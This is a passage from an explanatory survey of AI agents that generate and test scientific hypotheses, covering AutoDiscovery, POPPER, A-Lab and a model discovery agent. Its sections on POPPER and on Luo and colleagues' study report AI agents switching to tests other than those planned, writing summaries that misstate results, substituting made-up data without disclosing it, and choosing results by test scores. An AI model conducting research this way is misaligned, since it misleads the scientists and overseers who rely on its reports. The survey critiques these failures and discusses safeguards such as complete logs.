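The program combines the model's earlier and later answers itself because GPT-4o did this badly. In a test described in the February 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues took the hypothesis that health strongly predicts lifespan, for which the model's prior was 0.96, and gave the model 25 facts in favour and 25 against. Its answers then averaged 0.51, as if the prior had no effect. When the program combined these answers with the earlier ones, the result was 0.74.

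The test covers only one hypothesis and one model, and 0.74 isn't clearly the right answer. Under Bayes' rule, 25 facts in favour and 25 equally strong independent facts against would cancel out and leave the credence at 0.96. The program gets 0.74 because it gives equal weight to the answers from before and after the evidence, which puts the new mean about halfway between the two. The method could also count the prior twice, because the model may already take its earlier belief into account when it answers with the evidence in view.

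A more basic objection is that repeated answers from one model aren't independent evidence, so the program can make a belief look firmer just by taking more samples. In the worked example, the shift from Beta(9,3) to Beta(10,12) gives 3.5 bits of surprise. With 100 samples each time and the same proportions of "true" answers, the surprise would be about 37 bits, although the model would have no more information about the hypothesis. The original experiments used 30 samples for GPT-4o and only 8 for o4-mini.

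This did little harm to the original search, which only checked whether the mean crossed 0.5. The mean after the experiment is 0.45 with either 10 or 100 samples. The revised version avoids much of the problem by measuring surprise as the change in the mean, divided by the largest change that the settings allow. It also lets the user set the weight of the later answers, and this choice can determine what counts as a surprise. If the later answers in the worked example counted half as much, the mean would fall only to 9.5/17 ≈ 0.56, still above 0.5.

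True-or-false answers can also exaggerate a belief, since a model that is 75% sure might answer "true" every time. The revised version therefore offers five answers, from "definitely false" to "definitely true", scored from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. A sixth option, "cannot comment", separates ignorance from conflicting evidence. Thirty "uncertain" answers produce Beta(16,16), which is concentrated around one half, while 30 "cannot comment" answers leave the belief at Beta(1,1). The sixth option helps only if the model can tell when it lacks evidence.

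### Surprises that earlier findings had given away

The original AutoDiscovery elicited each prior as if the model had seen no earlier results. Suppose it has found that a compound protects nine strains of yeast, and each result counted as surprising. The same result in a tenth strain would count as just as surprising, so the reward would favour testing an eleventh.

Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, measured how often surprises are spurious. They asked GPT-5-mini the belief questions again for hypotheses from five datasets and counted any shift of at least 0.3 in the average answer as a surprise. With fixed priors, a run of 200 hypotheses produced 85.1 surprises on average. When the model first saw the 25 most similar earlier hypotheses and their results, there were 31.8 fewer. The researchers conclude that about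 37% of the original surprises were spurious.

The 37% is a net figure, because 53.5% of the original surprises disappeared but new ones appeared, equal to 16% of the original number. In the new cases, earlier findings had moved the model's belief away from the eventual result. The researchers treat these new surprises as a drawback of the method, but a scientist may want to see results that contradict what earlier ones suggested.

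Showing the model all the earlier findings, instead of only the 25 most similar, did not help. It removed slightly fewer surprises and, in longer runs of 800 hypotheses, used more than eight times as much text.

A small study with human experts found the same problem. Experts in neuroscience and social science judged about 50 hypotheses in each field after seeing the five most similar earlier findings. These findings changed the experts' own beliefs about half the time. Among the hypotheses that AutoDiscovery had rated as surprising, the experts judged that earlier findings already gave much of the answer for 13 of 44 in neuroscience (30%) and 8 of 32 in social science (25%). With so few cases, the true shares could plausibly be from 18% to 44% in neuroscience and from 13% to 42% in social science. The researchers have not yet published the study's details.

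The obvious remedy is to reward the search only for surprises that remain after the model has seen the earlier findings. On its own, this made almost no difference to how many such surprises the search found. The reward affects which branch the program extends, but the program then picks at random from the hypotheses that the model has proposed there, and many of those may be repetitive. The researchers therefore changed how the program picks:

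- **Filtering.** The program asks for the model's belief with and without the earlier findings. If the two differ by more than 0.2, it skips the hypothesis because the earlier findings probably imply the answer.
- **Variety.** Among the remaining hypotheses, it chooses the one least similar in meaning to those it has already tested.
- **Removing duplicates.** It discards near-copies during the search instead of afterwards.

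Each change catches something the others miss. The opposite of a tested hypothesis can count as new under the variety rule if nothing else nearby has been tested, but the filter removes it because its answer follows from the earlier result. A copy of an unsurprising hypothesis passes the filter because the model's belief was already right and doesn't change.

With all three changes, runs of 500 hypotheses produced about 41 more genuine surprises than the original search, an increase of 31%. The increase was 13% over the original search with duplicates removed, so removing duplicates accounted for roughly half of the improvement.

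"Genuine" here means only that the result was still surprising to GPT-5-mini after it had been given similar findings. The filter relies on nearly the same calculation as the final count, so the improvement doesn't show that the search found more true results. The filter could even protect mistakes: if an early finding is false, its consequences will look unsurprising, and the program will skip the tests that could have exposed the error. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their method may suppress hypotheses that are worth revisiting when the evidence is stronger or conflicting.

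### Bugs, noise and learning progress

An agent that seeks surprises will also pursue those caused by its own mistakes. If a bug in the code swaps the labels for treated and untreated yeast, a harmful compound will appear to protect the cells, and the agent will extend that branch of its search.

In the original study, Agarwal and colleagues checked 175 hypotheses from one dataset and judged that about 98% of the analyses had faithfully followed a valid plan. If 2% of the analyses in a run of 200 were faulty, those four or so could account for at most 5% of 85 surprises. But the annotators were the paper's own authors, and they worked from the plan, the analysis and a summary of the review, so they could have missed a bug that left no trace in these. The researchers also warn that the models sometimes invent variables that are not in the dataset.

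Noise has long been a problem for curious machines. Schmidhuber (2008) explains in *Driven by Compression Progress* that his 1990 agents earned a reward in proportion to their prediction error. Such a reward could keep a laboratory agent at its noisiest instrument. In 1991 he proposed instead rewarding improvement in an agent's predictions, which researchers now call *learning progress*.

The earlier yeast-well example shows the difference. The typical error in predicting the next well stays near 10%, so an agent rewarded for error would keep earning rewards by measuring more wells. The standard error of the average falls by 0.53 percentage points with the fifth well, but by only 0.005 points with the 101st. An agent rewarded for this improvement would soon move on to something else. It would also leave a dark room, where everything is predictable and there is nothing left to learn.

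A version from 1995 rewarded the agent according to how much an observation changed its beliefs, a quantity that Itti and Baldi later called Bayesian surprise. In principle, Bayesian surprise already protects an agent from fixating on noise, because once the agent has learned that a source is random, further random results don't change its beliefs.

This protection depends on memory, which the original AutoDiscovery's priors lacked. If it looked at a hundred small subgroups of patients and found a chance pattern in each, it could be surprised a hundred times. Priors that take earlier findings into account restore some of the protection, provided that those findings show how rarely such patterns hold up. (Testing hundreds of hypotheses on one dataset also produces false positives, which need a statistical correction of their own.)

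Learning progress is also a better reward than Bayesian surprise because it requires predictions to improve, whereas Bayesian surprise rewards any change in belief, even a change for the worse. The agent with the bug would be rewarded for surprise when it became convinced that the harmful compound protects yeast. But it would then predict the next plates badly, so it would get no reward for learning progress unless the same bug affected those plates too.

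Learning progress is hard to measure because it may be a small difference between two noisy estimates of error. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026), which Schmidhuber co-wrote, cites WorldLLM, a system that keeps written hypotheses about how its environment responds and revises them as it acts. WorldLLM did best when rewarded for prediction error. A version rewarded for learning progress did worse because that progress was hard to estimate.

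AutoDiscovery could not easily adopt such a reward, because it has no predictive model that improves as it works. Amayuelas and colleagues point out that its results stay in the search tree. Of the systems they examined, they still consider it the closest to open-ended curiosity, because it chooses its own questions, though only within datasets that people supply.

### Surprising to whom?

A model can be surprised by something that specialists have known for years. An agent whose priors were all backwards would be surprised by every sound experiment, so a large number of surprises may only show that the model was badly informed. Agarwal and colleagues accept that surprising a language model is only a proxy for novelty to people. They suggest including the published literature when computing surprise.

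AutoDiscovery's best-known finding came from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public dataset that scientists have studied for years. Ai2 ran the system on this data with cancer researchers at Providence, a US hospital group. Ai2 (2026) reports that the system found more immune activity than expected in invasive lobular carcinoma, a type of breast cancer long thought to provoke little immune response. The team found the same pattern in a second group of patients and then saw immune cells around the tumours in laboratory samples. According to GeekWire, the researchers cautioned that this doesn't prove immunotherapy would work.

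*Invasive lobular and ductal breast carcinoma differ in immune response* (2018) had already reported a similar result. It compared lobular tumours with the most common type of breast cancer, using the same public dataset, and reported higher activity of almost all types of immune cells in the lobular tumours. It used a second dataset to validate the comparison. AutoDiscovery's finding was therefore less new than the announcement suggests, although the laboratory samples added a different kind of evidence. The result may still have been worth finding again, because immunotherapy trials have largely left out patients with lobular tumours. Results that a field has neglected could be surprising to a model that has learned the field's prevailing view.

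Other users report both known and new findings. In Ai2's *How researchers are using AutoDiscovery*, the oncologist Kelly Paulson says the system first reproduced several expected results, such as the importance of immune activity in melanoma. This increased her team's confidence in it. The economist Sanchaita Hazra had been studying how academics edit AI-written text. The system found that authors with doctorates edited it much more than those with lower degrees. She had not been looking for this effect, and later confirmed it independently. A marine ecologist found some of the hypotheses "less valid" but still useful to examine.

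These are success stories that the developer chose to publish. Users had generated more than 46,000 hypotheses by late May 2026, according to Ai2's *Introducing AutoDiscovery* (2026), so a few confirmed findings can't show how often a surprise turns out to be true.

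## How can an agent test its own findings sceptically?

An agent that searches for surprises can produce hundreds of candidate findings, and many will be false even if it tests each one properly. Suppose it tests 1,000 hypotheses, of which 50 are true. Its tests detect 80% of true effects (their *power*) and wrongly confirm 5% of false hypotheses. The agent will report 40 true findings and about 48 false ones, so fewer than half of its findings are true.

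The result depends heavily on how many of the hypotheses are true. If 500 of the 1,000 were true, the same tests would give 400 true findings and 25 false ones. The result also depends on how many analyses the agent tries for each hypothesis. An agent that tries five independent analyses of a false hypothesis, and keeps any that passes, has a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of confirming it. With 50 true hypotheses in 1,000, that would mean about 215 false findings and at most 50 true ones. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* warns that language-model agents speed up this problem because they can produce plausible analyses and revise them endlessly.

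### Tests that a false claim would fail

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that observations can refute a general theory but never prove it. He complained that psychoanalysts could explain any behaviour, so nothing a patient did could count against their theory. He preferred theories that make risky predictions. By this standard, "the compound affects yeast in some way" is a poor hypothesis for an agent, because almost any result would fit it.

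Sceptical testing requires what the philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a *severe* test, one that the claim would probably have failed if it were false. A risky prediction is not enough if the test is too easy to pass.

The same data can test one claim severely and another only weakly. Suppose an agent knows exactly how well untreated yeast grows, and yeast in 25 wells treated with a compound grows 4% better on average. If the standard deviation between wells is 10%, the standard error of that average is 2%. If the compound did nothing, the average would have been below 4% about 98% of the time, so the claim that it helps has passed a severe test. But if the true improvement were exactly 3%, the average would have been below 4% only 69% of the time, so the data are weak evidence that the compound improves growth by more than 3%.

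### How POPPER gathers evidence

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, built a system that runs a series of such tests and keeps count of the evidence. They named it POPPER. One hypothesis they gave it was that a gene called ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, a signalling protein of the immune system. POPPER works in four steps:

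1. A design agent derives a testable implication, for example that ZAP70 is more active in tissues where genes of the interleukin-2 pathway are more active. It sees the column names and descriptions of the available data, but not the data.
2. Another language model rates how relevant the test is to the hypothesis, and the program discards tests with low ratings.
3. An execution agent writes and runs the analysis and returns a p-value.
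4. The program converts the p-value into an e-value and multiplies it by the earlier ones. It stops when the product reaches a threshold or the allowed number of tests runs out.

The *null hypothesis* is that there is no effect, here that ZAP70 does not regulate interleukin-2. The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null is true. An *e-value* is a non-negative measure of evidence against the null whose average is at most 1 if the null is true. POPPER's conversion in the ZAP70 example is

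e = 0.5/√p

If the null is true and the test is exact, *p* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average of 0.5/√p over that range is 1, as the definition requires. A p-value of 0.25 gives an e-value of 1 and leaves the product unchanged. A p-value of 0.0025 multiplies the product by 10, and a p-value of 1 halves it.

POPPER tries to refute the null hypothesis, not the scientist's hypothesis. If it fails, the scientist's hypothesis may still be true, because the tests may have been too weak. Huang and colleagues instruct the model that writes the final summary to answer "False" in this case, but a scientist should read that as "not confirmed".

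### Why the agent can stop at any time

An agent that stops testing as soon as the evidence looks favourable would normally make more errors than its tests are supposed to allow. E-values avoid this, and a bet helps explain why. The project's slides, *Popper handout*, note that an e-value can be interpreted as wealth. A gambler starts with £1 and bets against the null hypothesis at every test, and each e-value multiplies the gambler's money.

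Let Eᵢ be the gambler's money after test *i*. If the null is true, then whatever has happened so far,

average of Eᵢ given the earlier results = Eᵢ₋₁ × (average of eᵢ) ≤ Eᵢ₋₁

The gambler can't expect to gain from any test. Stopping is the same as leaving the money alone from then on, so no stopping rule can raise the average final amount above the original £1. Let *q* be the probability that the gambler stops with at least £10. The gambler's money never falls below zero, so the average is at least 10*q*. Since it is also at most 1, *q* can't exceed 0.1.

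An agent that accepts a hypothesis when the product reaches 10 will therefore confirm at most 10% of false hypotheses, however many tests it runs. For a 5% limit, the threshold would be 20. Allowing any number of tests makes each test more demanding. A single test needs a p-value of 0.0025 to bring the product to 10, although three tests with p-values of about 0.054 each would also reach it.

The published results for ZAP70 make it possible to check the arithmetic.

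| Test of ZAP70 | p-value | e-value | Reported product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical interactions with proteins of the interleukin-2 pathway | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| Correlation with pathway genes across tissues | 0.0088 | 5.33 | 2.67 |
| Effects of variants that change ZAP70's activity | none | none | none |
| Links between rare variants and immune traits | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.78 |

The three e-values multiply to about 61.5, twice the reported figure. The product matches that figure, apart from rounding, only if the failed third test counts as 0.5, which brings it to 30.7. The log of another run shows this happening when the execution agent could not carry out a test. The agent returned a p-value of 1, and the program entered an e-value of 0.5. But Huang and colleagues write that POPPER simply records a failed experiment and moves on, and their published algorithm leaves such tests out of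 the product.

Halving the product is the cautious choice, and POPPER would have accepted the hypothesis either way. But the discrepancy matters because readers can't reproduce the result from the published p-values alone.

### How well POPPER works

Huang and colleagues tested POPPER on 86 hypotheses from six fields, such as sociology and biology, and on two sets of 20 hypotheses about which genes regulate an immune protein. They shuffled the columns of the datasets to obtain false hypotheses. The target was to confirm at most 10% of these. The table gives the share that each method confirmed, followed by the method's power.

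| Method | Six fields | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3% / 63.8% | 8.2% / 58.0% | 8.5% / 59.1% |
| POPPER without the relevance check | 13.4% / 61.0% | 34.0% / 89.7% | 30.0% / 71.7% |
| Fisher's method of combining p-values, instead of e-values | 31.1% / 74.1% | 26.4% / 80.0% | 17.3% / 65.0% |
| A general coding agent | 7.8% / 38.3% | 0% / 1.0% | 0% / 2.0% |

The coding agent made few errors on the gene hypotheses because it confirmed almost nothing. POPPER kept its error rate close to the target and still found more than half of the true hypotheses. Without the relevance check, POPPER's error rate on the gene hypotheses rose to three times the target or more, even though the e-value mathematics had not changed.

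The choice of language model mattered even more. These results come from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. With the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, POPPER confirmed 78% of the false interleukin-2 hypotheses. The 10% limit holds only if the p-values are valid and the tests are relevant, and both conditions depend on the model.

Shuffled data may also be too easy a test. Shuffling breaks the link between a gene and the protein, but it probably removes many misleading patterns too. In real data, for example, many genes are active in immune cells without regulating interleukin-2, and an agent could mistake that activity for evidence of regulation.

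Huang and colleagues also compared POPPER with nine computational biologists and bioinformaticians, who each tested two interleukin-2 hypotheses. POPPER was 9.7 times faster and ran 2.5 times as many statistical tests. Its error rate and power did not differ significantly from the participants', but they tested only nine false hypotheses and nine true ones in total. Even if they had correctly rejected all nine false ones, their true error rate could be as high as about 28%. Two of the nine participants described themselves as beginners at analysing genetic data.

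Low error rates don't guarantee that most findings are true. If POPPER tested 1,000 hypotheses of which 50 were true, its rates for interleukin-2 would give 29 true findings and 78 false ones. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest stricter thresholds for large batches. To keep the chance of any false finding below 10%, an agent testing 1,000 hypotheses would have to accept only those whose product reached 10,000.

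A less demanding method limits the expected share of false findings instead. Each reported hypothesis needs a product of at least 1,000/(0.1 × *k*), where *k* is the number of findings the agent reports. If 40 hypotheses have products of at least 250, the agent can report all 40, and the expected share of false ones is at most 10%.

### How a language model can break the guarantee

One of the proof's three assumptions is that if the main hypothesis is false, there is no real effect for any of the tests to detect. POPPER violated this assumption in a run on LCP2, another gene that might regulate interleukin-2. After three tests the product was 0.41. The fourth test found that LCP2 was more active in immune tissues than elsewhere (p = 0.00008), which raised the product to 22.7. But a gene can be active in immune tissues for many reasons, so this test could easily have passed even if the hypothesis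 were false. In a different run, the design agent rejected the same kind of test for this reason. The benchmark counts the LCP2 hypothesis as true, so POPPER's answer was correct, but it relied on a test that was not severe.

That other run, on the gene RAB39A, ended in a false finding. The plan was to test whether DNA variants near RAB39A affect immune traits related to interleukin-2. The execution agent instead checked whether the variants affect the activity of RAB39A itself. Some do, with a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻¹³. This raised POPPER's product to about a million, which is very strong evidence, but for a different claim from the one it was meant to test.

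The relevance check can't catch such a switch, because it rates the plan and not the code the agent later runs. It is also somewhat lenient. In a sample of 90 planned tests, it rated about 85% as strongly relevant, while human raters gave that rating to 77%.

The proof also assumes that each e-value averages at most 1 given everything the agent has already seen. The agent must therefore choose a test without looking at the data that will decide the result. POPPER hides the data from the design agent, but the execution agent can see it. In the LCP2 run, the execution agent printed the gene's activity in all 54 tissues, sorted from highest to lowest, and only then decided which three to count as immune. It chose the tissues ranked first, second and fourth. These choices were sensible, but nobody can tell from the p-value whether it would have made them without seeing the ranking. If an agent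 tried three independent versions of a test and reported the smallest p-value, the average e-value under the null would be 1.6 instead of 1.

Reusing data causes a similar problem. For the gene GRAP2, POPPER ran four tests on the same table of gene activity and multiplied their e-values to get 20.9. Three of the tests measured the correlation between GRAP2 and interleukin-2, first directly, then after adjusting for a third gene, and then in comparison with random genes. Once the agent has seen the first correlation, it can expect the other two results to be favourable as well, so they should not count as new evidence. If the agent had fixed the number of tests in advance, it could have averaged the four e-values instead, which is valid even when the tests overlap and gives only 2.3.

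Huang and colleagues require that the model's training be independent of the data. But language models have been trained on many papers based on public biological databases, so a model could choose a test because its training data included the result, even if the agent never opened the dataset.

The remaining assumption is that the agent bases its decision to stop only on results it has already counted. An agent breaks this assumption if it runs a test, sees that the result would lower the product, and leaves the result out. If it drops every test with a p-value above 0.25, the average factor under the null rises from 1 to 1.25. Over five tests, the average product could reach 1.25⁵ ≈ 3.1, so the proven limit on the error rate would be 31% instead of 10%.

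Huang and colleagues saw no signs of such selective reporting in 128 failed runs, but they did find many misread p-values and tests that didn't follow from the hypothesis. They had a language model classify the failures and checked 30 of its labels by hand. The final summary can be wrong even when the log is complete. In the LCP2 run, the first test never ran and the second found none of the expected protein interactions, but the summary reported a strong correlation and significant interactions.

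### Undisclosed data and selected results

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) reports that two AI systems left important information out of the research papers they wrote. The systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, design machine-learning experiments, run them and write up the results. The test task was to work out a hidden rule that accepts or rejects sequences of coloured shapes. The researchers invented this task, so the underlying language models could not have seen it before.

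In one experiment, researchers secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data. Even a program that had learned the rule perfectly would disagree with the flipped labels, so it should score about 80% or 70%. A much higher score would suggest cheating or error. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of its 20 runs and 97% in another.

Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 sometimes replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data they had made up, but neither looked at the test data. The replacements happened in two of Agent Laboratory's 20 runs and five of The AI Scientist v2's. Agent Laboratory's papers disclosed neither case, and The AI Scientist v2's papers sometimes omitted the change too. One reason recorded in Agent Laboratory's logs was that training was faster on made-up data.

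The other main problem was choosing results by their test scores. A researcher should choose between methods using separate validation data and use the test data only once, at the end. Suppose five methods are all 70% accurate. On a test set of 100 cases, the best of the five will score about 75% on average, purely by luck.

To test whether the systems made this mistake, Luo and colleagues gave each system's selection step five versions of a project. In the control condition, the version with the best training and validation scores also had the best test score. They then reversed the test scores and changed nothing else. The table shows how often each system picked the versions with the best and worst training and validation scores, in 200 trials per condition.

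| System and version picked | Control | Test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory, best version | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory, worst version | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2, best version | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2, worst version | 0% | 49.0% |

Both systems therefore relied on test scores when deciding what to report. This came from the scaffold, which showed the scores to the model that made the selection. Hiding the scores until the end would remove the problem.

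Press coverage described the findings more harshly. According to NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*, Shah told a conference in Vancouver that the agents fabricated results when experiments didn't go as expected and reported only the best of several runs. The preprint supports the claim about selective reporting, but it documents fabricated datasets rather than fabricated results. It reports no evidence that the systems deliberately chose flattering measures of performance. NDTV also quotes developers of both tools. Samuel Schmidgall, who co-developed Agent Laboratory, called the core findings "worth taking seriously", and Jeff Clune said his team does not advocate publishing the systems' output as it is.

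A complete log would expose both problems. It would list every run, so a reader could see that the reported result was the best of five, and it would include the code that loaded or generated the data. Luo and colleagues measured the benefit by asking a language model to detect four kinds of flaw, some of which they had planted. The model was right 51% of the time with only the paper, no better than guessing, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code.

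Even with the logs, the model is too unreliable to use alone. It caught 78% of flawed projects but also flagged 30% of sound ones. If one project in ten had a given flaw, only about 22% of the model's warnings would be correct. A log also helps only if it is complete, so the scaffold should write it automatically instead of leaving the agent to decide what to include.

### Doubting the interpretation of a measurement

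A-Lab's robots carried out real experiments, but its software accepted one interpretation of the results too quickly. The laboratory mixed and heated powders to make materials that computer models had predicted. It then recorded each product's X-ray scattering pattern, whose peaks depend on how the atoms are arranged. Software compared this pattern with the predicted one to determine whether the synthesis had worked, and changed the recipe if it had not. In 2023, A-Lab's developers reported that it had made 41 new materials out of 58 targets in 17 days.

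Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluded that none of the materials was new. They found problems in 35 of the 36 cases that A-Lab had classed as full successes, and some cases had more than one:

- In 24 cases, there was no evidence that the atoms had the predicted arrangement, and a known material could explain the pattern.
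- In 18, the predicted pattern fitted the measured one so badly that it proved nothing.
- In 8, the researchers had used a different structure from the predicted one to fit the data.
- In 3, the material was already in the standard database.

Most of the predicted materials in the first group were variants of known ones. The predictions gave each metal its own fixed positions in the crystal, whereas in the known materials the metals share those positions at random. For a compound of magnesium, nickel and oxygen, the fixed arrangement should produce an extra peak in the diffraction pattern at about 21°, but the measured pattern had no such peak. An agent could have checked for this peak if it had asked what would count against its claim.

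For a compound of tin, antimony, lead and oxygen, the calculated patterns of the two versions are almost identical. A good match was likely whichever version the robots had made, so finding one was not a severe test. Leeman and colleagues fitted the data with some tin oxide and a known relative of the pigment Naples yellow. They argue that anyone who claims a new material must first try to explain the measurements with known materials.

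Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) amended the original A-Lab paper in *Author Correction*. They explain that by "novel" they had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. They removed one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. After re-analysing the X-ray patterns by hand, they upheld 36 of the remaining 40 successes and called the other four inconclusive from X-ray diffraction alone.

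A-Lab's own developers did the re-analysis, although independent reviewers checked it. If the re-analysis is right, the software was correct about 90% of the time. But an agent should have been much less confident that the target was new to science than that the robots had made it, until it had ruled out known materials. The software's verdict also determined what the robots did next, so once it recorded a success, nothing prompted A-Lab to test that material further.

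### When to repeat a test and when to try a different one

Repeating an experiment is the best way to check whether a finding arose by chance. In the first example, the agent had 40 true findings and 48 false ones. If it repeats every test with new data and the errors are independent, about 32 true findings and two false ones will pass again, which raises the share of true findings from 46% to 93%.

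Repetition helps much less if the errors have a common cause. Suppose half of the false findings come from a fault that affects every repeat, such as a contaminated chemical. After one repeat, the agent is left with 32 true findings and about 25 false ones. After another, it has about 26 true and 24 false. The second repeat slightly lowers the share of findings that are true, because it removes a fifth of the true findings and almost none of the false ones.

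A different kind of test would help more, even if it were weaker. Suppose the contaminated chemical doesn't affect this test, but it detects only 60% of true effects and wrongly confirms 10% of false claims. It would confirm 24 true findings and about five false ones from the original 88, so 83% of the confirmed findings would be true.

An agent should repeat a test when its main doubt is whether the result was luck, and look for another kind of evidence when it doubts what the result means. If yeast growth is noisy, testing more wells would help. Another X-ray scan of A-Lab's tin compound would only reproduce the same ambiguous pattern.

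The new evidence also has to distinguish between the remaining explanations. Measuring which elements a material contains is quite different from X-ray diffraction, but it often couldn't tell A-Lab's predicted compounds from known ones, because both contained the same elements in the same proportions. The agent would need a method sensitive to how the atoms are arranged.

Some findings need both kinds of check, and AutoDiscovery's finding about lobular breast cancer got both. The second group of patients made it less likely that the finding was due to chance, and the immune cells in the tumour samples made it less likely that the researchers had misinterpreted the gene data.

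## What should an agent do when none of its hypotheses is right?

A well-chosen test can distinguish between the explanations an agent has thought of, but it can't supply a missing one. An agent whose list may not include the true explanation faces an *open hypothesis space*. In that situation, the usual way of calculating credences can make the agent almost certain of a false explanation.

### Almost certain and wrong

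Suppose one law predicts that a measurement will come out at 10 and another predicts 14. The noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, the agent gives each law a credence of 0.5, and the reading is 20. With normal noise, the probability of a reading is proportional to e^(−z²/2), where z is its distance from the prediction in standard deviations. The first law misses by five standard deviations and the second by three, so Bayes' rule favours the second by

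e^(−3²/2) / e^(−5²/2) = e⁸ ≈ 3,000 to 1

The agent's credence in the second law rises to 0.9997. But if that law were true, a reading this far from 14 would occur only about once in 370 measurements. The likelihood ratio is large only because the reading is even less probable under the first law.

The experiment will look like a great success to the agent, because the entropy of its credences has fallen from 1 bit to 0.004 bits. Every further experiment therefore has a tiny expected information gain. A second reading of 20 would make things worse by raising the odds to about nine million to one.

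Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, trace the problem to the calculation's assumption that one of the listed hypotheses is exactly true, which the scientist using it usually doesn't believe. They argue that every model used in social science is false, and that an analyst with enough data could reject any of them. Posterior probabilities rank such models but don't show what is wrong with the best one.

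### Does the best model fit at all?

A *predictive check* tests whether the data look like something the model would produce. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) describes the usual version, in which a program simulates many datasets from the fitted model and compares them with the real one. The comparison often uses a single statistic, such as an average or a maximum. *Mixture priors for replication studies* (2024) defines the check's p-value as the probability that the statistic is larger in a simulated dataset than in the real one. Values close to 0 or 1 suggest a poor fit. In the example, only 0.13% of readings simulated from the second law would exceed 20.

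Gelman and Shalizi give an example from their own work on income and voting in the United States. They first assumed that income had the same effect in every state. When they plotted the model's predictions against survey averages, the curves didn't fit the data, so they let the effect vary by state. In the new model, rich and poor voters differed much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They never calculated the probability that either model was true.

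The choice of statistic limits what a check can find. A model that gets the average growth of yeast right will pass a check on the average even if it gets the shape of the growth curve wrong. *Bayesian Workflow* recommends running a few simple checks to guard against gross errors, but offers no general rule for choosing checks.

A check is also too lenient if it uses the data the model was fitted to. If the second law had an adjustable constant, the agent could tune it until the law predicted exactly 20, and the law would pass the check. A new measurement under different conditions is a harder test.

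A check can fail because the agent has underestimated the noise, even if the law is right. If the noise had a standard deviation of 4, the second law would miss by only 1.5 standard deviations, and the odds in its favour would be about 7 to 1 instead of 3,000 to 1. The agent should therefore check the instrument before it looks for new physics. It should also count its checks, because even when a law is true, about one reading in 370 will miss its prediction by three standard deviations or more.

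Passing a check also doesn't show that the list of hypotheses is complete. In the BCY1 study, Adam's model would have passed a check even though it left out the gene's role in regulation. A check can reveal a missing explanation only if the listed hypotheses predict a different result from the missing one.

### Reserving probability for the unlisted

An agent can also set aside some probability for explanations it hasn't thought of. To update this reserve, it has to assume what an unlisted explanation would predict. A crude option is to treat all readings between 0 and 40 as equally likely, which gives each unit of the scale a probability of 0.025. The second law gives the unit around 20 a probability of about 0.0022, so a reading of 20 is about 11 times as likely under the unlisted explanation as under the second law.

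The table shows how much probability the unlisted explanation would have after the reading, if the two laws shared the rest equally beforehand.

| Reserve before the reading | Range assumed for the unlisted explanation | Reserve after a reading of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 to 40 | 19% |
| 5% | 0 to 40 | 54% |
| 20% | 0 to 40 | 85% |
| 5% | 0 to 400 | 11% |

With a reserve of 5% and the narrower range, the agent's credence in the second law would end at 46% instead of 99.97%. If the reading had been 15, which the second law predicts well, the reserve would have fallen from 5% to 1.4%.

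The weakness of this method is that nobody knows what an unlisted explanation would predict, so the range is a guess. In the last row, making it ten times wider cuts the answer from 54% to 11%. The size of the initial reserve is easier to justify, because an agent with a record of settled questions can count how often the right answer was missing from its first list.

### Asking for new hypotheses when the fit fails

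A failed check may give little guidance on how to build a better model, as *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) points out. In *Model Discovery Agent*, Kevin Murphy of the University of British Columbia describes a system (MDA) that uses a language model for this job. The language model only proposes hypotheses, and ordinary numerical programs do the rest.

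MDA keeps a pool of explicit equations. In its tests on enzymes, a program fits each equation's unknown constants to the data and computes a score:

score = N ln(squared error / N) + C ln N

*N* is the number of measurements and *C* the number of fitted constants. Each equation gets a weight proportional to e^(−score/2), so equations with lower scores get more weight. The second term penalises extra constants. With 20 measurements, an extra constant must cut the squared error by at least 14% to lower the score.

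MDA next runs the experiment for which the weighted equations' predictions differ most. This is a quick way to approximate choosing the experiment with the highest expected information gain. A program then checks how far the best equation's predictions are from the measurements. If the error is small, MDA continues with the same pool. If it is too large, MDA gives the language model the data, the equations already tried and their errors, and the model proposes six new equations. The program fits and weights these in the same way and drops the worst if the pool is full.

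MDA divides all its weight among the equations already in its pool, so it relies on its check of fit to detect a missing equation. In one simulated reaction, an equation had more than 90% of the weight after eight measurements and fitted well enough for MDA to shrink its pool from 14 equations to six. After 15 measurements the fit was no longer adequate, and one of the language model's new proposals sharply reduced the error.

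The check uses the median error so that one bad measurement doesn't start a search. Murphy acknowledges that this can also delay the response to a single informative failure. If eleven readings were within 3% of their predictions and the twelfth, the reading of 20, missed by 30%, the median error would still be below 3%.

### How well the Model Discovery Agent works

Murphy first tested MDA on 57 simulated enzyme reactions, running it three times on each. The reaction rates depended on up to seven conditions, such as temperature and acidity. In each run, MDA started with three measurements and chose 22 more. A run passed if the final equation predicted reaction rates under new conditions closely enough. MDA passed in 78.4% of runs, compared with 15.8% for LLM-AutoSciLab, an earlier agent that used the same language model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

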